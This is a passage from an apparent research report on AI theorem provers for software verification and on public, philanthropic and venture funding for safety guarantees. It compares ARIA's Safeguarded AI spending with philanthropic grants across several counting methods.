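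Other reports of savings are less detailed. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used agents to write and verify several pieces of security software, and estimates that supervising them cost 20 to 40 times less than supervising comparable verification by hand. The company Theorem says that AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean and verified the translations without help. Theorem, which is reporting on its own product, estimates that the whole job would have taken people about 2.75 person-years.

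Verified software can still fail. Philipp found defects that the prover could not detect, and needed tests and human review to deal with them. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes fed large numbers of unusual inputs to a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow. The bug was in the Lean runtime, the unverified software that runs compiled Lean programs, so the proof did not cover it.

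Larger programs also remain difficult for AI. *Vero* (2026) tested whether agents can write and verify a whole codebase, using a benchmark of 43 multi-part programs, and found that they struggle with organising the whole project rather than with individual proofs. The benchmark largely leaves out programs in which several processes run at once, such as those that control access to shared data. A prover has to consider every order in which the steps of those processes might occur, and two processes of 10 steps each have 184,756 possible orders.

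None of these projects needed a model of the physical world, and their teams could take the requirements from an existing program, a published standard or a general rule, such as that a program must never crash. The projects are therefore weak evidence of how well the same approach would work for the power grids and supply chains in ARIA's original plan.

### How public and philanthropic funders responded

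As proofs become cheaper, a funder might spend more on tools and specifications, because each pound produces more verified software, or spend less, because companies will develop theorem-proving AI anyway.

ARIA used both arguments when it moved the £18m from machine learning to tools. It expected companies to supply the AI, and it thought better tools would make that AI more useful. How much theorem proving itself influenced the decision is less clear. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann cites METR's measurements and Epoch AI's index of general AI ability to support her claim that AI had progressed faster than expected. She lists the papers on AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 only as further reading.

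The Lean version of CompCert adds support for ARIA's decision because Wang and colleagues' agents ran on OpenAI's general-purpose models, not on the kind of specialised prover that a new non-profit might have trained. The amount of work that went into checking statements also supports spending on tools for reviewers.

Coefficient Giving has shown no comparable change. It is not known to have cited better provers as a reason for its 2026 grants to Resolution and to Jacob Tsimerman's institute, or to have cut any funding because it expected companies to do the work.

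It is unclear whether the UK's AI Security Institute or DARPA has changed its plans because of AI provers, but one programme from each shows no sign of it. The institute's Alignment Project funds alignment research in general, and DARPA's HACMS programme ended before these provers existed.

### Venture capital for provers

Investors responded more clearly. The table lists the dated funding rounds reported in Silicon Valley Daily's *Harmonic Lands $100 Million Series B* (2025) and *Harmonic Raises $120 Million Series C* (2025), in The Indian Express's *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), and by Lanyon AI (2026).

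| Date | Company | Raised | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Harmonic | $75m | Not given | Sequoia Capital |
| July 2025 | Harmonic | $100m | Nearly $900m | Kleiner Perkins |
| November 2025 | Harmonic | $120m | $1.45bn | Ribbit Capital |
| March 2026 | AxiomMath | $200m | $1.6bn | Menlo Ventures |
| August 2026 | Lanyon AI | $10.6m | Not given | Dimension |

Harmonic and AxiomMath raised $495m between them in these rounds. This total doesn't measure spending on verification, and both companies began with mathematics. Harmonic's valuation rose by about 60% between July and November 2025, a period in which Aristotle reached gold-medal standard. AxiomMath was a year old and had about 20 employees when it raised its $200m, three months after its prover got a perfect score on the Putnam problems.

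The investors were interested in software as well as mathematics. Matt Kraning of Menlo Ventures said the biggest problem with AI-written code is not knowing when it contains a bug, and he saw "early signs" that technology like AxiomMath's could help. AxiomMath's technology had been trained on mathematical proofs, but the company also reported high scores on a test of software verification. This supports the idea that skill at proving theorems carries over to verifying programs, though the company has an interest in saying so.

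Smaller companies have raised money on similar promises. Midas raised $10m to check the outputs of AI systems mathematically before they reach customers. Lanyon AI is trying to prevent mismatches between a program and its proof. Its language model writes a specification, and conventional software then generates both the code and the proof from it. People would still have to check the specification.

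Private investment may also pay for some of the shared groundwork that donors have supported. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, AxiomMath's agents translated the Stacks Project, a free reference work on algebra and geometry of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. The company wants to give AI agents a verified foundation for writing software. How much this reduces the need for philanthropy depends on whether others can build on the library and whether AxiomMath keeps maintaining it.

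Harmonic has since moved towards industries where customers might pay for proofs. On 27 October 2026 it said that Aristotle could verify software written in C and chip designs written in Verilog, according to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. The US fusion laboratory DIII-D said that Aristotle had rebuilt part of its reactor-control software in four hours from a research paper and a 254-word prompt. This work brings a commercial prover close to the physical systems ARIA has set aside for now. But rebuilding the software is much easier than proving that the reactor will stay within safe limits, which would also require a trustworthy model of the reactor.

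## Comparing public and philanthropic spending

The money ARIA has committed to safety guarantees for AI is about 13 times the total of philanthropists' known direct grants. The amount ARIA has spent is about four times that total, and philanthropic funding is larger than ARIA's if adjacent funding is included.

### Rules for the count

The count covers grants made from 2015 to 2026 and ARIA's commitment to the end of 2027. It converts dollars at $1.30 to the pound, a round figure close to the market rate in November 2025, and does not adjust for inflation. The exchange rate has little effect on the main ratio, which is 13.4 at $1.30, 12.4 at $1.20 and 14.4 at $1.40.

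Commitments, awards and spending can differ widely. ARIA committed £59m to Safeguarded AI as a whole. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) for July to September lists one of the resulting awards, a 27-month contract worth £3,998,455 with the software company Obsidian Systems. Spread evenly, that would be about £444,000 every three months, but the invoices in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) for January to March show payments of only £196,028. In the same three months, the research lab Ink & Switch received £396,796, compared with £229,000 if its contract were paid evenly. These lists omit payments of £25,000 or less, so the true sums may be slightly higher.

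Most private donors do not announce a budget before choosing grants, so the amount they commit is the same as the amount they award. They rarely publish how much they have paid out.

Each sum counts once, under the funder that supplied it. Open Philanthropy gave the National Science Foundation $5m of its planned $20m budget, so $5m counts as philanthropy and $15m as public money. The $10.9m that NSF announced for the first 11 projects includes an unspecified amount from Open Philanthropy, so adding the $5m to it would count some of the money twice. If Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of that round, as it did of the planned budget, its part was about $2.7m. Open Philanthropy's contribution to the 2015 grant round appears only in the Future of Life Institute's total.

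Venture capital is outside the count because it is neither public nor philanthropic.

### What ARIA has awarded

ARIA's web pages for its theory and seed projects omit the size of each award, but its quarterly lists give the value of each award over £25,000 and name the recipient, unless it is an individual. The *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) for July to September has 22 awards for Safeguarded AI, worth £5.35m. The *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists add 11 awards for January to March and seven for April to June, and the list with Obsidian's contract adds nine. The list for early 2026 has one new award and one large extension.

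The lists don't show which part of the programme each award belongs to, so the groups in this table are inferences from the recipients, sums and dates.

| Probable purpose | Awards | Total | Sum on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 | £5.35m | Up to £3.5m for the first year |
| Backend software and interfaces | 5 | £12.82m | £14.2m |
| Sociotechnical work | 6 | £3.07m | £3.4m |
| Application pilots | 8 | £4.03m | £5.4m |
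| Planning grants for machine learning | 2 | £0.21m | £1m |
| Other or unclear | 7 | £3.34m | – |
| Extension for Topos Research UK | – | £0.60m | – |
| **Total** | **50** | **£29.4m** | |

The total is a minimum because it leaves out some awards, including those from the last quarters of 2024 and 2025 and the £22m that ARIA awarded for cybersecurity later in 2026. Adding the cybersecurity projects brings known awards to £51.4m. Some of the later sums include value-added tax, but the 2024 sums do not. The 2024 list also shows two identical awards of £89,484 to the University of Oxford on the same day, one of which may be a duplicate.

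ARIA appears to have spent more on theory than the £3.5m it offered. If all 22 awards in the 2024 list were for theory, they averaged about £243,000, compared with £159,000 if ARIA had kept to that budget. Excluding the one award that lasts two years, the total is still £4.66m.

The lists also allow an estimate of spending on the 15 seed projects, which could receive up to £500,000 each, or £7.5m in total. Thirteen awards listed under ARIA's wider research area, "Mathematics for Safe AI", total £4.42m. Metaculus and Timaeus, which both have seed projects, appear under Safeguarded AI instead, with awards of £497,156 and £186,017. If those are their seed awards, the 15 projects cost £5.1m, about two-thirds of the maximum. The £29.4m above also includes these two awards, and would be £28.7m without them.

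The 2025 list includes a 15-month award of £994,424 to Zeroth Research, the nonprofit Mirco Giacobbe leads. That is about 85% of the ARIA funding Zeroth listed on Manifund.

### How the awards fit within £59m

ARIA's programme page gives a figure of £59m for the work that Ammann directs, but ARIA's 2024 list put the total programme budget at "circa £30-50M".

The awards make it harder to see how the changes of 2025 and 2026 fit within the £59m commitment. ARIA had already awarded £28.6m in the quarters listed here when it cancelled the machine-learning award in November 2025. Ammann then moved that award's £18m, 31% of the £59m, to tooling. Adding this £18m and the £22m for cybersecurity to the earlier awards gives £68.6m, almost £10m more than the commitment.

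ARIA may have used part of the £18m for cybersecurity or raised the budget. Projects that closed early may also not have spent their full awards, since ARIA's funding agreements let it stop future payments with 60 days' notice. An award is firmer than a commitment, but ARIA doesn't have to pay all of it.

### What ARIA has spent

ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) gives spending on the whole of "Mathematics for Safe AI", including the seeds, as £2.3m in the year to March 2025 and £14.6m in the year to March 2026. ARIA therefore spent at most £16.9m on Safeguarded AI in those two years.

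The £59m averages about £17m a year over the three and a half years from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. By March 2026, ARIA was halfway through that period and had spent at most 29% of the money. It would need to spend £2m a month to use the other £42.1m in the remaining 21 months, compared with £1.2m a month in the latest financial year.

ARIA could reach that rate, because most of the large tooling contracts began only in summer 2025 and the cybersecurity teams came later. But it doesn't aim to spend its full budget. It spent £152.3m across all its work in 2025–26, 17% less than its authorised limit, and says it adjusts funding as evidence comes in. The programme could end with part of the £59m unspent.

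The annual report records costs when recipients become entitled to payment, not when they are paid. At the end of March 2026, ARIA owed £28.7m for research across all its programmes, a figure it had partly estimated. It normally pays in arrears, after checking what a team has spent. If ARIA was the funder, Giacobbe may have meant only this when he wrote that payments to Zeroth were in arrears.

The £16.9m also excludes ARIA's general running costs. Staff and other operations cost £23.7m in 2025–26, and dividing that in proportion to research spending would add about £2.7m for "Mathematics for Safe AI". The comparison leaves this out because the philanthropic figures also exclude donors' running costs.

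The programme page now lists Safeguarded AI under a different research area, "Trust Everything, Everywhere", where spending was £322,000 in 2025–26. Anyone tracking the programme's future spending may therefore have to check both areas.

### Direct and adjacent funding by funder

The table gives commitments where a funder has announced one, and awards otherwise.

| Funder | Direct | Adjacent | Years | Source |
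|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | £59m | None | 2024–2027 | Ammann's programme page |
| ARIA, seed projects | Not separated | About £5.1m | 2025–2026 | ARIA's award lists |
| NSF, without Open Philanthropy's $5m | $15m | None | 2023–2024 | NSF's call for proposals |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Undisclosed | £27m | 2026 | Computer Weekly |
| DARPA, HACMS | None | Not counted | 2012–2017 | Fisher and colleagues |
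| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | $5m | About $187m | 2016–2026 | Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving and Resolution |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 round | $0.59m | $0.25m | 2015 | Future of Life Institute |
| Future of Life Institute, later grants | Undisclosed | Part of LawZero's $30m | 2016–2026 | – |
| LawZero's donors together | None | About $30m | 2025 | Reported at its launch |
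| Zeroth's anonymous donor and the Long-Term Future Fund | $0.13m | None | 2024–2025 | Manifund |
| Donors to Atlas Computing and Topos Institute | Not separated | About $2m | From 2023 | Atlas Computing and Cause IQ |
| Schmidt Sciences, specification tools | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 2025 | Schmidt Sciences |
| Donors to the Beneficial AI Foundation | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | – | – |
| Donors to mathematics and Lean | None | $61.5m | 2021–2026 | Renaissance Philanthropy and CoinDesk |

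Known direct philanthropy totals $5.7m (£4.4m), and known adjacent philanthropy totals about $281m (£216m). The mathematics row combines the AI for Math Fund, Alex Gerko's gifts to Lean FRO and Mathlib, and Charles Hoskinson's gift to Carnegie Mellon. It omits smaller gifts and the $15m from the Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI. That $15m is partly corporate and includes resources as well as cash.

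The £27m for the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project includes contributions from companies. If a tenth of that went to safety guarantees, direct public funding would rise by £2.7m, or about 4%. ARIA backs the project and signed a collaboration agreement with the institute in July 2025. If ARIA's contribution came out of money already in the table, adding the £27m would count it twice.

DARPA's HACMS programme counts as adjacent funding because it developed verified software for military vehicles, not AI safety. The table includes no amount for HACMS or DARPA's other formal-methods work. Including these amounts would increase only the public total in the wider count.

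### How the ratio changes

The first six rows of this table compare direct funding only.

| Version of the count | Public | Philanthropic | Public to philanthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's commitment | £59m | £4.4m | 13.4 to 1 |
| ARIA's commitment plus NSF's own money | £70.5m | £4.4m | 16 to 1 |
| ARIA's commitment without cybersecurity | £37m | £4.4m | 8.4 to 1 |
| ARIA's known awards | £51.4m | £4.4m | 11.7 to 1 |
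| ARIA's known awards without cybersecurity | £29.4m | £4.4m | 6.7 to 1 |
| ARIA's spending to March 2026 | At most £16.9m | At most £4.4m | 3.8 to 1 |
| Direct and adjacent, ARIA only | £64.1m | £220.7m | 1 to 3.4 |
| Direct and adjacent, all public funders | £102.6m | £220.7m | 1 to 2.2 |
| The same without the grant to Resolution | £102.6m | £97.6m | 1.05 to 1 |

Comparing awards is the fairest way to compare direct funding, because it treats ARIA and private donors alike. Excluding the cybersecurity projects changes this comparison more than any other adjustment, and there is a case for excluding them because they are borderline as direct funding. The row for ARIA's commitment without cybersecurity assumes that the whole £22m came from the £59m. If ARIA added money from elsewhere, that row understates what was left for other work.

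Both figures in the spending row are upper limits. ARIA's includes the seeds, and the philanthropic figure assumes that donors and NSF had paid out every dollar by March 2026. They probably had not, since some of NSF's projects run beyond that date. But subtracting the full value of the seeds would reduce ARIA's figure to £11.8m and the ratio to 2.7 to 1.

The direct philanthropic total is so small that one grant can change the ratio substantially. Another $5m would cut the first ratio from 13.4 to 7.2. Counting Atlas Computing's founding donations of nearly $1m as direct would instead cut it to about 11.4. Only six of NSF's first 11 projects mainly concern guarantees or verification, so a stricter definition that counted six-elevenths of Open Philanthropy's $5m would raise the ratio to about 22.

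The choice of years affects the comparison even more. Open Philanthropy's grant dates from 2023 and the Future of Life Institute's from 2015, so direct philanthropy since the start of 2024 comes to about $134,000. ARIA's commitment is more than 500 times that. That ratio reflects the lack of known grants in those years more than any change in donors' interest.

Including adjacent funding reverses the result and puts philanthropists ahead, largely because of Coefficient Giving's $160m grant to Resolution in 2026. That grant makes up more than half of the philanthropic money in the table. Counting only its base sum of $108m would still leave philanthropists ahead of public funders by about 1.8 to 1. Without the grant, public funders are very slightly ahead, and including any sum for DARPA would widen their lead.

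### What holds in every count

ARIA has put more money into direct work than all known philanthropic grants combined, whether measured by what it has committed, awarded or spent. This is true even without the cybersecurity projects and at any plausible exchange rate.

Undisclosed grants are the main source of doubt about this comparison. To match ARIA's known awards of £51.4m, donors would need to have made about $61m in direct grants that don't appear in the table, more than ten times the known total. Matching ARIA's spending to March 2026 would take only about $16m in such grants. The Future of Life Institute could have afforded that after Vitalik Buterin's donation in 2021, though there is no sign in its known grants that it gave so much to this work.

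Most philanthropic money near this field supports work broader than guarantees. Adjacent grants make up 98% of the philanthropic total, or 96% without Resolution. Even without Resolution, undisclosed direct grants would have to total well over $100m to bring the adjacent share below half.

The ratio of public to philanthropic spending depends on what is counted. For direct work, "several times as much" is a better description of ARIA's funding relative to philanthropy than "13 times". For the wider field, the figures don't establish whether public funders or philanthropists spend more, because the answer depends on whether a grant for alignment theory is counted.
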